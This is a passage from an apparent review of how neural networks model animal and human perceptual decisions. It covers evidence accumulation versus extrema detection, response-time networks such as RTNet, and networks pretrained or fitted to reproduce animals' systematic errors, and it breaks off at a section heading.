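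When the viewing time varied, all three models could become more accurate with longer viewing, the accumulator by averaging out noise and the other two by having to guess less often. When the subject chose when to answer, the snapshot decider could be told apart from the accumulator because its sampling time doesn't depend on the strength of the motion. The extrema detector still behaved like an accumulator. When Stine and colleagues fitted an accumulator to the detector's mean response times, it accurately predicted the detector's choices.

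Even the full distribution of response times may not show which rule produced it. An extrema detector's decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common. A response time also includes non-decision time, for steps such as moving the eyes or hand. Human response times don't look exponential, but adding a normally distributed non-decision time to an exponential one gives a lopsided hump with a long tail of slow responses, a shape psychologists already use to describe human data. For this to work, the detector only needs a non-decision time 50 to 150 milliseconds longer than the accumulator's. Stine and colleagues generated 600 artificial data sets from the two rules and checked whether a standard statistical comparison could identify which rule had produced each one. With 10 trials at each motion strength, the comparison gave no strong support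 to either rule in 181 of 200 cases. This fell to 63 of 200 with 100 trials and one of 200 with 1,000.

The imitation therefore depends on two unknowns, the strength of the signal and the non-decision time. Stine and colleagues designed an experiment to estimate both. Six people judged random dots, in some blocks answering whenever they liked and in others watching for a time that the experimenters varied. Both kinds of block used the same dots, so one signal strength should fit both. In extra trials, all the dots moved together and people answered as fast as they could without making mistakes. Deciding takes hardly any time in such trials, so the response times gave a direct estimate of the non-decision time, between 0.33 and 0.42 seconds.

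With those constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every person. It needed a signal four to nearly seven times as strong as accumulation did, and it still predicted psychometric curves that were too shallow, because people were more accurate than a detector with their response times could be. Accumulation without loss closely predicted the behaviour of three people. Leaky accumulation, with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, fitted two others better, and for these two, extrema detection had predicted the choices better than perfect accumulation. No model explained the sixth person's behaviour. Six people are too few to say how common each strategy is, but the result shows that individuals can differ in a way that averaging across subjects would hide. Stine and colleagues acknowledge that their own group had earlier inferred strategies from the kinds of evidence they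 now question.

### Adding up evidence in monkeys, people and rats

Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, replied that a better-controlled stimulus makes it much easier to distinguish accumulation from extrema detection and snapshots. In the random-dot task the experimenter sets the average motion, but the random jumps add momentary evidence that the experimenter does not set. They reanalysed experiments in which the experimenter had set the strength of every sample. Two monkeys watched sequences of seven motion pulses, for 72,137 and 33,416 trials. Nine people judged the overall tilt of five to ten striped patches, and five rats reported which side a sound was louder on, from 10 or 20 samples of 50 milliseconds each. Accumulation fitted every subject better than either alternative.

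A good fit alone would not settle the matter, because the accumulation model had a free weight for every sample and so was almost guaranteed to match the shape of any kernel. Some of the other tests depend less on this flexibility. One uses the fact that a decider relying on a single sample per trial can only be as accurate as that sample allows. Eight of the nine people were more accurate than the best possible snapshot decider, and six were more accurate than the best possible extrema detector.

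Another test uses trials on which the two rules give different answers. In a sequence with strengths of +2, +2, −5, +2, +1, +2 and +1, where positive numbers favour "right", the total is +5, so an accumulator should answer "right", but the most extreme sample favours "left". Such trials made up 2.6% of one monkey's data and 5.5% of the other's, over 1,800 trials for each animal. Both monkeys followed the total more often than the most extreme sample, and so did the people and the rats.

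Hyafil and colleagues also examined how early and late evidence combine. Suppose the first half of a sequence points strongly to the right and the second half is neutral. An accumulator will almost always answer "right", whereas a decider that attends to only one half, chosen at random, will do so about 75% of the time, because it guesses whenever it attends to the neutral half. The researchers plotted choices against early and late evidence together, and in all three species these "integration maps" largely matched those of an accumulator, though one monkey's was less clear. A memoryless network that had to wait until the end of such a sequence to answer would fail this test, since it could use only the last sample.

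One of their tests failed to separate the rules. When the extrema detector was fitted to the monkeys' choices, its own choices depended on sample strength in the same smooth way as an accumulator's. In principle, an extrema detector should ignore weak samples and respond fully to strong ones, but the best-fitting one had so much internal noise that even weak samples often crossed its threshold.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Stine and colleagues showed that the usual analyses of random-dot data can't establish that subjects accumulate evidence, but their own stricter test still ruled out extrema detection for every subject. Hyafil and colleagues showed that animals and people accumulate evidence when the stimulus arrives in discrete samples of known strength. They analysed only tasks in which the experimenter ended the stimulus, so we can learn little from their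 results about how a subject decides when to stop.

### Why image-recognition networks make poor deciders

These tests need stimuli whose evidence the experimenter can measure. For a photograph or a handwritten digit, nobody knows in advance how much evidence the picture contains. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* points out that accumulation models usually don't specify how a visual stimulus becomes evidence. Networks trained to recognise images can turn a picture into evidence, but a standard one gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture. It also does the same amount of computation for a clear digit as for a smudged one, because both pass once through the same layers. It therefore has no response times to compare with a person's and no way to trade accuracy for speed.

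Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) changed both properties in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. Their network, RTNet, has an ordinary eight-layer design, but training gives each connection a probability distribution over plausible strengths. RTNet judges an image by drawing one strength for every connection and passing the image through the resulting network, which yields some evidence for each possible digit. It adds this evidence to a running total for each digit, then repeats the process with newly drawn strengths. The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer, and the number of passes is the response time. If an image looks like a 4 on some passes and a 9 on others, neither total grows quickly and the answer takes longer. Because the draws are random, the same image can also get different answers on different occasions.

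Rafiei and colleagues first tried adding the same amount of noise to every connection of a trained network. That amount was too small for some connections and too large for others, and accumulating evidence over repeated passes through the network often did not improve accuracy.

### RTNet against people and rival networks

Sixty people identified the digits 1 to 8 in visual noise. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and people then chose a digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half the images had light noise and half had heavy noise, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy. Everyone saw the same 480 images twice, which let the researchers measure how often a person gave different answers to the same image.

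The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet and 60 copies of each of three rivals. CNet delays the signals between its blocks of layers, so its early answers are based on incomplete processing. BLNet is a recurrent network that processes the image repeatedly. MSDNet has an output after each layer and can stop at an early one if it is confident enough. The researchers adjusted the noise in each network's images until its overall accuracy matched that of the people, then set its thresholds to match people's accuracy when they were told to respond quickly and when they were told to respond accurately. The networks therefore matched people's overall accuracy because they were fitted to it, but they could have failed the other comparisons.

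All four networks became faster and less accurate under speed pressure, and all were more confident when they were right. Other patterns separated them:

- People gave different answers to the two showings of an image 36% of the time and RTNet did so 20% of the time. The rivals never did, because their designers included no randomness.
- People, RTNet, CNet and BLNet took longer over errors than over correct answers. MSDNet showed the reverse, because most of its errors came from decisions in its early layers.
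- People's response times were more skewed for easy images and under accuracy instructions. Only RTNet reproduced both effects. (The paper's opening list of human signatures has skew increasing with difficulty, which is the opposite of what its own data show.)

The randomness comparison favoured RTNet from the start, as its designers admit. A harder test was to predict people's behaviour on individual images that the networks had not seen in training. People differ, so even a perfect model of the average person would not predict each individual perfectly. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, the researchers correlated each person's results with the average of the other 59. The table shows how close the networks came to it. It also shows how many copies were slower on hard images, as all 60 people were.

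| Network | Copies slower on hard images | Accuracy, share of ceiling | Response time, share of ceiling | Confidence, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 58 of 60 | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| CNet | 23 of 60 | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| BLNet | 59 of 60 | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 36 of 60 | 16.1% | 50% | 51.3% |

The accuracy entries for CNet and MSDNet may be unreliable, because the paper reports test statistics for the two networks that are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

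The difference between easy and hard images also raises these correlations, and any reasonable model captures that difference. When each of the four conditions was analyzed separately, RTNet still did significantly better than CNet in 8 of 12 comparisons and better than BLNet and MSDNet in 7 of 12 each, and it never did significantly worse. RTNet also predicted the group's response times better than any single participant did, but this comparison favored the network because its predictions were averaged over 60 copies, while each person had seen an image only twice.

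RTNet's success shows that accumulation combined with a network that processes images is enough to reproduce the human patterns. Rafiei and colleagues call this success "hardly surprising", since they built RTNet on the same principle as accumulation models that already reproduce human behaviour. Their experiment doesn't show that accumulation is necessary, because none of the rival models was a version of RTNet without the running totals. A version that answered at the first pass with an extreme output would have been the natural control, because extrema detection imitates accumulation well elsewhere. The rivals also had far fewer possible response times, which made it harder for them to match a smooth distribution.

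Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) later used RTNet to compare seven ways people might compute their confidence in the digit task, in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*.

### Networks that learn when to answer

Thomas Serre's group at Brown University started instead from recurrent networks. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) derived a measure of response time from how a network's uncertainty changes over time. This measure followed the human pattern across four tasks, including perceptual grouping and scene categorisation. But uncertainty is not the same as response time, and in people the two do not always change together.

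*RTify* (Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) trains a stopping rule for a recurrent network that has already learned its task and whose connections are frozen. A small added function turns the network's state at each step into one number, the evidence, and the network answers when the running total of these numbers passes a threshold. Both the function and the threshold are learned. Because the total crosses the threshold at a whole-numbered step, ordinary training methods can't calculate how a small change would affect the timing. Cheng and colleagues approximate the effect from the slope of the total. If the total is rising by 0.5 per step, raising the threshold by 0.1 delays the answer by about 0.2 steps.

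They trained the rule in two ways. In the first, they fitted it to the response times of 21 people who had done about 40,000 random-dot trials. The network's response times matched the whole human distribution at every coherence. When they fitted only the times of correct answers, the network's accuracy was still close to the human level. In the second, they used no human data and instead penalised the network for taking time. Its response times still resembled people's, and did so more closely than the uncertainty measure's did.

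A good fit with this accumulator doesn't show that the network adds up evidence gradually. The learned function can be nonlinear, so it could return zero for ordinary states and a huge number for an extreme one, making the running total act as an extrema detector. The frozen network beneath the accumulator also has its own memory.

On a task with pictures of objects, response times from the version without human data correlated with people's at 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the uncertainty measure. When Cheng and colleagues removed the images with the highest model values, the correlation for the model's response times was 0.41, but the correlation for the uncertainty measure fell to 0.05. A few very hard images had produced nearly all of the uncertainty measure's agreement with people. In a conference abstract, *Integrating vision and decision-making models with end-to-end trainable recurrent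 neural networks*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for random dots. A simple response-time function applied to a vision network failed to capture the distribution of human times. The drift-diffusion model did much better, and a recurrent circuit trained together with the vision network did better still.

More recent models derive response times from other principles. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) trained a network to represent digits economically as firing rates, from which it generates random spikes. A second network counts the spikes and answers once its uncertainty about the digit is low enough. Without training on human behaviour, the model gave variable answers and right-skewed response times. It also took longer when there were more possible digits,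 in line with Hick's law, the finding that response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. These comparisons with human behaviour cover only overall trends. The model's time has no fixed unit, and the human example of trading speed for accuracy came from a memory task.

Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, penalised a recurrent network for every processing step and let it use more steps on some photographs than on others. The time it took on each photograph correlated with human response times at 0.299, or 0.258 after controlling for image difficulty. Both the network and the people were fastest on cars and slowest on deer, but people recognised horses quickly and the network did not.

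*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.796, for VGGT, a vision model with no recurrence. People and the model picked the odd one out from a set of images, and the researchers compared people's response times with the earliest of the model's 24 layers at which its final answer appeared and remained stable. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer. The two correlations are not comparable, because this one used averages over groups of trials (the statistics imply 19 groups), which removes much of the noise. A model that accumulates nothing over time can track human response times, so such a correlation mostly shows that the same stimuli are hard for both.

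### Which measures discriminate best

Two species can be equally good at a task and still go wrong in different ways. In one memory task, monkeys and people saw a sequence of four pictures and had to say whether the last matched the first. They were similarly proficient at most versions of this and related tasks. When the last picture instead matched the second or third, the right answer was "no". People wrongly said "yes" equally often in both cases. Monkeys did so more often when it matched the second, as if they were judging how long ago they had seen the picture.

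Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, used reward to train networks of 5 to 500 units on these tasks for up to 50,000 trials. In the four-picture task, the networks first answered at random, then made the monkeys' pattern of errors, and finally made the human pattern. Tsuda and colleagues suggest that monkeys and people may be at different points on the same path of learning. In some versions of the tasks, the networks showed no monkey-like stage, although in some of these it appeared when the researchers tested the networks more often or on more trials. The idea would gain support if monkeys that trained for longer began to make the errors people make.

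Tsuda and colleagues analysed a 25-unit network and traced its monkey-like errors to the way its internal states were organised partway through training. The networks' errors did not come from judging how recently a picture had appeared. An error pattern can therefore rule out a strategy without showing which one produced it.

Errors best distinguish decision rules when experimenters design trials on which the rules give different answers, as in the sequences whose largest sample disagrees with the total. Stimulus-by-stimulus agreement is the next most useful measure, if researchers compare it with a noise ceiling and check that a few hard stimuli don't account for it. This measure separated RTNet from three networks that also traded speed for accuracy. But agreement depends on a network's visual processing as well as its decision rule. Butkus and colleagues found that networks with few layers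 tended to make the same errors as one another, and different errors from deeper networks.

Full response-time distributions can reveal that a network doesn't match animals or humans even when its average times look right. Of 60 copies of BLNet, 59 were slower on hard images, but the network's distributions often had two peaks or a tail on the wrong side. Full distributions are weaker at distinguishing accumulation from extrema detection, unless the experimenter has measured the non-decision time separately or collected thousands of trials per subject. Average accuracy and response time at each difficulty are the least useful for telling decision processes apart, although they are the measures researchers most often use to present a network as animal-like.

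## Why do trained networks often decide better than animals, and can that be repaired?

Training pushes a network towards fewer errors or more reward, so a habit that reduces reward tends to disappear if the network has enough units and trains for long enough. Animals can keep such habits for tens of thousands of trials. This is a serious objection to using task-trained networks as models of animals, because a network that has reached the best possible policy no longer makes the errors needed to check whether it decides as the animal does.

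The objection is mainly about animals' systematic errors, because the gap in overall accuracy is easier to close. A researcher can add noise to a network's input to lower its accuracy to an animal's, as Rafiei and colleagues did to match their networks with people. But added noise mostly causes errors on hard trials, whereas many of an animal's errors are systematic and depend on things unrelated to the current stimulus, such as what happened on the previous trial.

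### A network close to the ideal on a mouse task

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 22 neuroscience laboratories, trains mice on a task in which recent trials help predict the next one. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct response earns water. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which covers 139 mice, each session starts with 90 trials on which both sides are equally likely. Blocks of 20 to 100 trials follow, in which the patch appears on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side switches from block to block. The mouse gets no signal when the block changes. On some trials the patch has zero contrast and cannot be seen, but one side still earns the reward, so a mouse that has worked out which side is favoured can beat chance.

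Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, trained a recurrent network of 50 units on a simulated version of the mouse task. At each step the network received one noisy number for each side, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean was μ, between 0 and 2.5, on the stimulus side and 0 on the other. A third input carried feedback of −0.05 for each step of waiting, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The network answered when it gave either side a probability above 0.9. Training was supervised, with the correct side as the target, so the feedback served only as an input.

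Schaeffer and colleagues compared the network with an ideal Bayesian decider, which combines what is likely before the trial with the evidence that arrives during it. If the decider knows the stimulus strength μ, each step adds μ(o_R − o_L) to the log odds of "right" over "left", where o_R and o_L are the two noisy numbers. When the stimulus is on the right, this averages μ² per step. Knowing that the current block favours the right adds log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 once, at the start. The block therefore adds as much as about five and a half steps of evidence when μ is 0.5 (1.39/0.25), but less than a quarter of a step when μ is 2.5 (1.39/6.25). So an ideal decider relies on the block when the stimulus is weak and almost ignores it when the stimulus is strong.

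The researchers used two versions of this decider. The "Bayesian actor" chose when to answer, using the same 0.9 rule as the network. The "Bayesian observer" received only the evidence that the network had collected before answering, so comparing it with the network shows how well the network used that evidence. Both versions had the rules of the task built in, whereas the network had to learn them.

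The network answered about 85.5% of trials correctly and nearly matched the Bayesian observer at every stimulus strength. It also adjusted to a new block almost as fast as the observer did. It fell short of the Bayesian actor in two small ways: it answered too soon when the stimulus was weak, and it gave the block slightly too little weight.

To find out why, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network of only two units to imitate the activity of the large one. One unit, s, held the estimate of the current stimulus side and the other, b, the estimate of the block. With d = o_R − o_L, its update rule was approximately

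s(next) = tanh(0.54 s + 0.31 b + 0.20 d)

b(next) = tanh(0.19 s + 0.84 b + 0.04 d)

Each piece of evidence moves the stimulus estimate, s, five times as far as the block estimate, b. While both estimates are small, tanh has little effect, and the weights imply that one mixture of s and b fades by only about 2.5% per step while another fades by about 60%. The slow mixture stores the memory of past trials. In the full network it corresponds to a line attractor, a continuous row of stable activity states that can hold a running total. Because the slow mixture contains some of s as well as b, it tilts the next decision towards the more likely side. But the network can't update one estimate without the other, so a single trial with strong evidence shifts its block estimate too far. The Bayesian versions avoid this by updating the block estimate only after each trial, once the correct side is known.

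Schaeffer and colleagues left the comparison with real mice to future work. The simulated strengths don't correspond to particular contrasts on a screen, so comparing the network's accuracy with a mouse's would mean little. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* shows that mice do use the blocks, since their psychometric curves shift from block to block, and *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* defines the best possible estimate of the block as a benchmark for them. But *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes mice on this task as switching between internal states with different strategies. The trained network has nothing comparable. It also hardly uses the feedback, which has weights of only 0.005 and 0.021 in the two-unit version, so it can barely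 treat an error differently from a success.

### Rats that set aside what they know after an error

Rats do treat them differently. Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, played rats a mixture of a high and a low tone and gave them water for correctly reporting which was louder. The correct answer was the same as on the previous trial 70% of the time in some blocks of 200 trials and 20% in others. The ten rats in the main group averaged about 56,000 trials each.

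After a correct answer, every rat leaned towards repeating it in the repeating blocks and towards switching in the alternating blocks. This lean grew over a run of five to ten correct repetitions or alternations, but a single error removed almost all of it, however long the run had been. The lean returned after the next correct answer, so the rats had not forgotten the pattern. They also responded faster to expected sounds after correct trials, but not after errors. The researchers tested whether the rats were forgetting during the five-second time-out that followed each error, and found that shorter time-outs made no difference.

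Ignoring the pattern after an error wastes information when there are only two options. A rat that chose left and earned nothing knows that right was correct, so in a repeating block it should favour right on the next trial. The rats were correct on 76% of trials after a success and 72% after an error, and ignoring the pattern after errors probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, trained recurrent networks on the same task. The networks outperformed the rats because they readily learned to use the sequence after errors as well as after correct answers. Molano-Mazón and colleagues suggest that rats have a structural prior, a way of learning adapted to natural environments, where a reward is much more informative than its absence. For example, an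 animal that finds food under one of many bushes learns where food was, but finding none rules out only that bush.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the number of options. Suppose the correct option stays the same from one trial to the next with probability 0.7, the other options share the remaining 0.3 equally, and nothing else distinguishes the unchosen options. Before any new evidence, the best guess on the next trial is then correct with the following probabilities.

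| Number of options | After a correct choice | After an error | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 8 | 70% | 13.7% | 12.5% |

With eight options, a subject that ignores the past after an error does almost as well as one that uses it. Molano-Mazón and colleagues tested the idea by first training networks on a task with more than two options. On the rats' two-option task, these networks ignored the sequence after errors and used it after correct answers, as the rats did, even though the networks had not been trained on the rats' choices.

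The pretrained networks' activity kept an accurate record of the sequence whether the last answer was right or wrong. After an error, the networks' dynamics changed so that this record temporarily did not affect how they classified the sound. That would explain why a rat's bias can return in full after one correct answer.

Katzner and Busse (2023), in a commentary on the work, write that it has revealed structural priors. The result supports a weaker claim, that pretraining with many options is enough to produce the rats' habit in a network. An earlier study from the same group suggests another possible cause. Molano-Mazon, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task*, trained 217 networks of 16 units on a similar task without pretraining. Early in training, all of them ignored the sequence after errors, but about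 half later learned to use it. Larger networks and networks that received their previous action and reward as inputs were more likely to learn this. The group concluded that rats may settle for a worse strategy that is easier to reach, because their computing capacity or time is limited.

The two explanations make the same prediction about the errors that prompted them. All ten rats still showed the habit after long training, which is some evidence against the idea that they just needed more time. But there is no way to convert a number of rat trials into an equivalent number of network trials. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* had already proposed too little training as one reason why people and monkeys fall short of ideal inference. It noted that this is hard to test rigorously because subjects may have met similar problems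 in natural life.

### Sending networks to kindergarten

*Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals* (Hocker, Constantinople and Savin, 2024) also starts from the point that an animal is not a blank slate when it enters an experiment. Its task comes from experiments with rats and tests waiting rather than perception. On each trial the subject learns the size of a reward and can wait for it or give up and start a new trial. In the networks' version the delay was random, with a mean of 2.5 seconds, and on 20% of trials no reward came, so the researchers could measure how long a network would wait before giving up. Trials came in blocks that averaged about 40 trials and changed without notice. Low blocks offered 5, 10 or 20 units of reward, high blocks offered 20, 40 or 80, and mixed blocks offered all five amounts. Rats wait longer for 20 units in a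 low block than in a high one.

This is what they should do. Hocker and colleagues calculated the best waiting time as

t* = λ [log(R p) − log(R_av λ)]

where λ is the mean delay, R the offer, p the probability that the reward will come at all, and R_av the average reward earned in the current block. Doubling the offer adds 2.5 × log 2 ≈ 1.7 seconds to the best waiting time. Doubling the average reward takes the same 1.7 seconds away, because giving up costs less when better offers are likely to follow.

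Before training on the full task, the networks learned four simple "kindergarten" tasks: holding a value in memory, counting elapsed time, adding up a stimulus, and inferring which block they were in. They then went through stages that copied the rats' gradual training. Hocker and colleagues compared these networks with some that had only the gradual stages and some that went straight to the full task. The kindergarten networks earned the most reward and were the only ones that waited as rats do. The others either waited equally long for 20 units in every block or waited longer in the high blocks, the reverse of what rats do. Pretraining on irrelevant tasks did not produce the rats' behaviour.

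The kindergarten networks became more like rats by getting better at the task. Without pretraining, the networks had done worse than they could have, which is a different problem from the one in the rats' sound task. The experiment shows that pretraining can determine which strategy a network finds, but it doesn't show that suitable pretraining will give a network an animal's bad habits. The researchers also built in part of the result, because one kindergarten task taught the networks to identify the block, and the kindergarten tasks stayed in the training objective during the full task. The networks still had to discover for themselves how to use the block when deciding how long to wait.

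There is separate evidence that the order of training affects both people and networks. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, 200 people learned a single perceptual decision task. They learned better when the difficulty rose gradually than when it stayed fixed or varied at random, and so did a small network. A sequence of trials designed to hamper the network's learning also hampered the people's learning.

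### Training a network on the mistakes themselves

A researcher can also train a network directly on an animal's behaviour, including its errors, instead of imitating the animal's past. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) did this in *Setting up for failure*, using a test of visual memory. The subject sees two coloured items in different places. After a delay, a cue shows which one to recall, and the subject reports its colour on a colour circle. People sometimes report the colour of the other item. These "swap errors" are more frequent when the two items were close together, and two macaques made them on roughly 10% of trials in a similar task.

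Networks trained in the usual way don't make swap errors, in which a person reports the colour of the wrong item. Suppose that, given the information a network has, one of two items has an 80% chance of being the right one, and their colours are 90° apart on the colour circle. The usual training minimises the average squared distance between the answer and the correct colour, so the best answer is a compromise about 14° from the likelier colour on every trial. A person who makes swap errors instead reports the likelier colour on most trials and the other colour occasionally. Radmard and colleagues tried to provoke swaps in an ordinary network by placing the items closer together than they had been in training and by adding noise to its activity, but neither worked.

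Radmard and colleagues therefore trained networks to reproduce the whole spread of responses, with a method adapted from the diffusion models that image generators use to turn random noise into a picture. After the cue, the network's output starts as noise and moves gradually towards one of the two colours, ending at the wrong one as often as the responses in the training data do. Real experiments yield too few trials for this training, so the data came from a statistical model of these swap errors. The researchers chose that model's parameters by hand to produce typical patterns, without fitting them to a particular set of subjects.

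They then compared the networks with recordings from the macaques' lateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. Before the cue, the colours of the upper and lower items formed two rings of neural activity, in planes at right angles to each other. Around the time of the cue, the planes turned until they were parallel. Networks trained to swap on 5–10% of trials showed the same turn. Networks trained for accuracy and networks trained with the diffusion method on data without swaps showed only part of it. In a version where the items could be anywhere on a circle, the turn resembled the macaques' only when swaps were more frequent for items close together.

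The networks weren't trained on the recordings, and fitting behaviour didn't guarantee this match, so the match is additional evidence. That evidence comes from two monkeys, and the resemblance is mostly in shape. Radmard and colleagues can't yet explain why networks reproduce the turn only when they learn to make errors.

### Networks small enough to read

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people. The tasks involved learning from reward, not perception. In the simplest, one option paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds occasionally swapped without warning. The network received the subject's last choice and its outcome, and learned to predict the next choice. Ji-An and colleagues tested the predictions on trials held out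 from training.

These networks outperformed more than 30 established models at predicting the animals' choices. Those models included ideal Bayesian models with full knowledge of the task, so the animals' behaviour was not ideal. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten in a typical model, so it needs more data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform these models. After first training a large network on many animals and then using it to train a tiny network for one mouse, 350 trials were enough.

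When the fitted network has one unit, a researcher can plot how each possible outcome changes the subject's preference. For an ideal decider in the 70/30 task, an unrewarded choice of option A is exactly as informative as a rewarded choice of option B. Either one shifts the log odds by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 towards B. In the network fitted to one monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the preference towards indifference rather than towards the other option. The rats' habit was different, but both animals learned less from an unrewarded choice than they could have.

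Researchers can also get ideas for new rules from the fitted networks. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option. With this drift added, a standard learning model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

Ji-An and colleagues made the same plots for an agent they had trained to maximise reward in a harder task. Its preferences changed much like those of an ideal Bayesian decider and unlike those of animals performing the same task. Here the over-performance objection applies to how the agent learns as well as to how many answers it gets right.

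### Do the repairs explain the errors or build them in?

Fitting a network to an animal's choices makes it err as the animal does, but the task then no longer explains the network's decisions. The network has the animal's habits because the data contained them, so the fit doesn't explain where they came from. The fitted network also has no goal, so there is no reason to expect it to respond as the animal would if the experimenter changed the rewards. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from outside the fitted data, such as from held-back trials, neural recordings, or a simple rule that a researcher extracts from the network and tests separately.

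Fitting is still a good way to learn what rule a particular monkey follows, as opposed to why monkeys follow it. For that purpose, a two-unit network fitted to that monkey's behavior is more informative than an agent that plays the game better than any monkey does.

The pretraining experiments can in principle explain errors, because the researchers supply a history and the errors emerge from it. How much they explain depends on how freely the researchers could choose that history. Molano-Mazón and colleagues knew the rats' habit before they looked for an environment that would produce it. They chose one with more than two options, which is a plausible general feature, though nobody has measured how often a wild rat faces two options or ten. Hocker and colleagues chose their kindergarten tasks by breaking the target task into parts, so their choice was tied much more closely to the behaviour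 they wanted.

Another repair is to impose an animal's limits on the network. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, networks without limits found the optimal strategy, which differed substantially from people's strategy on the same task. A processing bottleneck pushed the networks towards the step-by-step strategy that people use, and memory limits changed how much they reconsidered earlier decisions. The network closest to people had all the limits that the researchers had inferred from human behaviour. Such a model can explain errors if its limits are measured separately, but it is closer to a fit than an explanation if they are inferred from the same choices it is meant to explain.

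Experimenters could change the rats' history as well as the networks'. They could train some rats on the sound task with three or four ports and others with only two, then compare how the groups behave after an error with two ports. If experience with many options causes the habit, it should be stronger in the first group. If the habit is a stage of learning, much longer training with two ports should lead some rats to abandon it, as about half of the unpretrained networks did in 2019. If evolution fixed it, neither change may have much effect. In that case, the best remaining test would be to record from the rats' brains after an error and see whether information about past trials survives but stops influencing the choice, as in the pretrained networks.

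## Does similar neural activity mean the same mechanism?

Even if experimenters made those recordings and the rats' activity after an error looked like the networks', the rats might be using a different mechanism. Neuroscientists have studied this problem most thoroughly in a task where the correct answer to a stimulus depends on the context. In 2013, a trained network matched monkeys' neural activity on this task, and its mechanism became a leading hypothesis for how the monkeys' brains performed it. In 2024, a team including two of the original researchers showed that networks with quite different mechanisms also matched the activity.

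### One cloud of dots, two questions

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, added colour to the random-dot task. The dots were red or green, and the strength of the motion and the dominant colour varied independently from trial to trial. A symbol at the centre of the screen showed the monkey which feature to judge. In the motion context, the monkey had to look at the target on the side the dots were moving towards, and in the colour context, at the target that matched the dominant colour. It saw the dots for 750 milliseconds, waited for up to 1.5 seconds, and then answered with an eye movement.

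Two macaques, A and F, learned to do this well. Monkey A's choices depended strongly on motion and weakly on colour in the motion context, and the reverse in the colour context. Its brain must therefore have limited the effect of the irrelevant evidence on the choice. A common explanation was early selection, in which sensory areas weaken the irrelevant signal before it reaches the region that makes the decision.

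To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select and launch eye movements. They collected 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters of neurons. Most of these units responded to several things at once, such as the coming choice, the context and the strength of the motion. The researchers could learn little from any single unit, so they analysed the units together. With two units, one could plot the firing rate of one against that of the other. Each moment's activity would be a point, and a whole trial would be a path, or trajectory. The same approach works for hundreds of units, but the plot has hundreds of dimensions.

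Their method, targeted dimensionality reduction, finds the few directions in this space that matter for the task. It first keeps the 12 patterns of activity that account for most of the variation across the population, which removes noise. It then uses regression to estimate how much each unit's firing rate depends on the choice, the motion, the colour and the context. The units' coefficients for the choice define a direction called the choice axis, and a researcher can read the upcoming choice from the population's position along it. The coefficients for the other three variables define directions in the same way, and a final step makes all four perpendicular.

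In both contexts, the activity moved gradually along the same choice axis, in opposite directions for the two answers, as a running total would. The evidence also pushed the activity away from this axis in an arc, and stronger evidence produced a larger arc. The arcs were about the same size for the irrelevant feature as for the relevant one. Strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices in the colour context, yet it pushed the activity further along the motion axis than intermediate motion did in the motion context, where intermediate motion had a large effect on choices. This is hard to reconcile with early selection, because the size of the signal that reached the prefrontal cortex did not determine whether it influenced the choice.

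Mante and colleagues also rejected two models in which the brain changes the angle between the input and the choice axis. In one, the input turns towards the choice axis when it is relevant. In the other, the choice axis turns towards the relevant input. Both models predict that the axes change direction between the two contexts, but they hardly did. The data supported these conclusions for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for a choice, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early selection of colour.

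### The mechanism in the trained network

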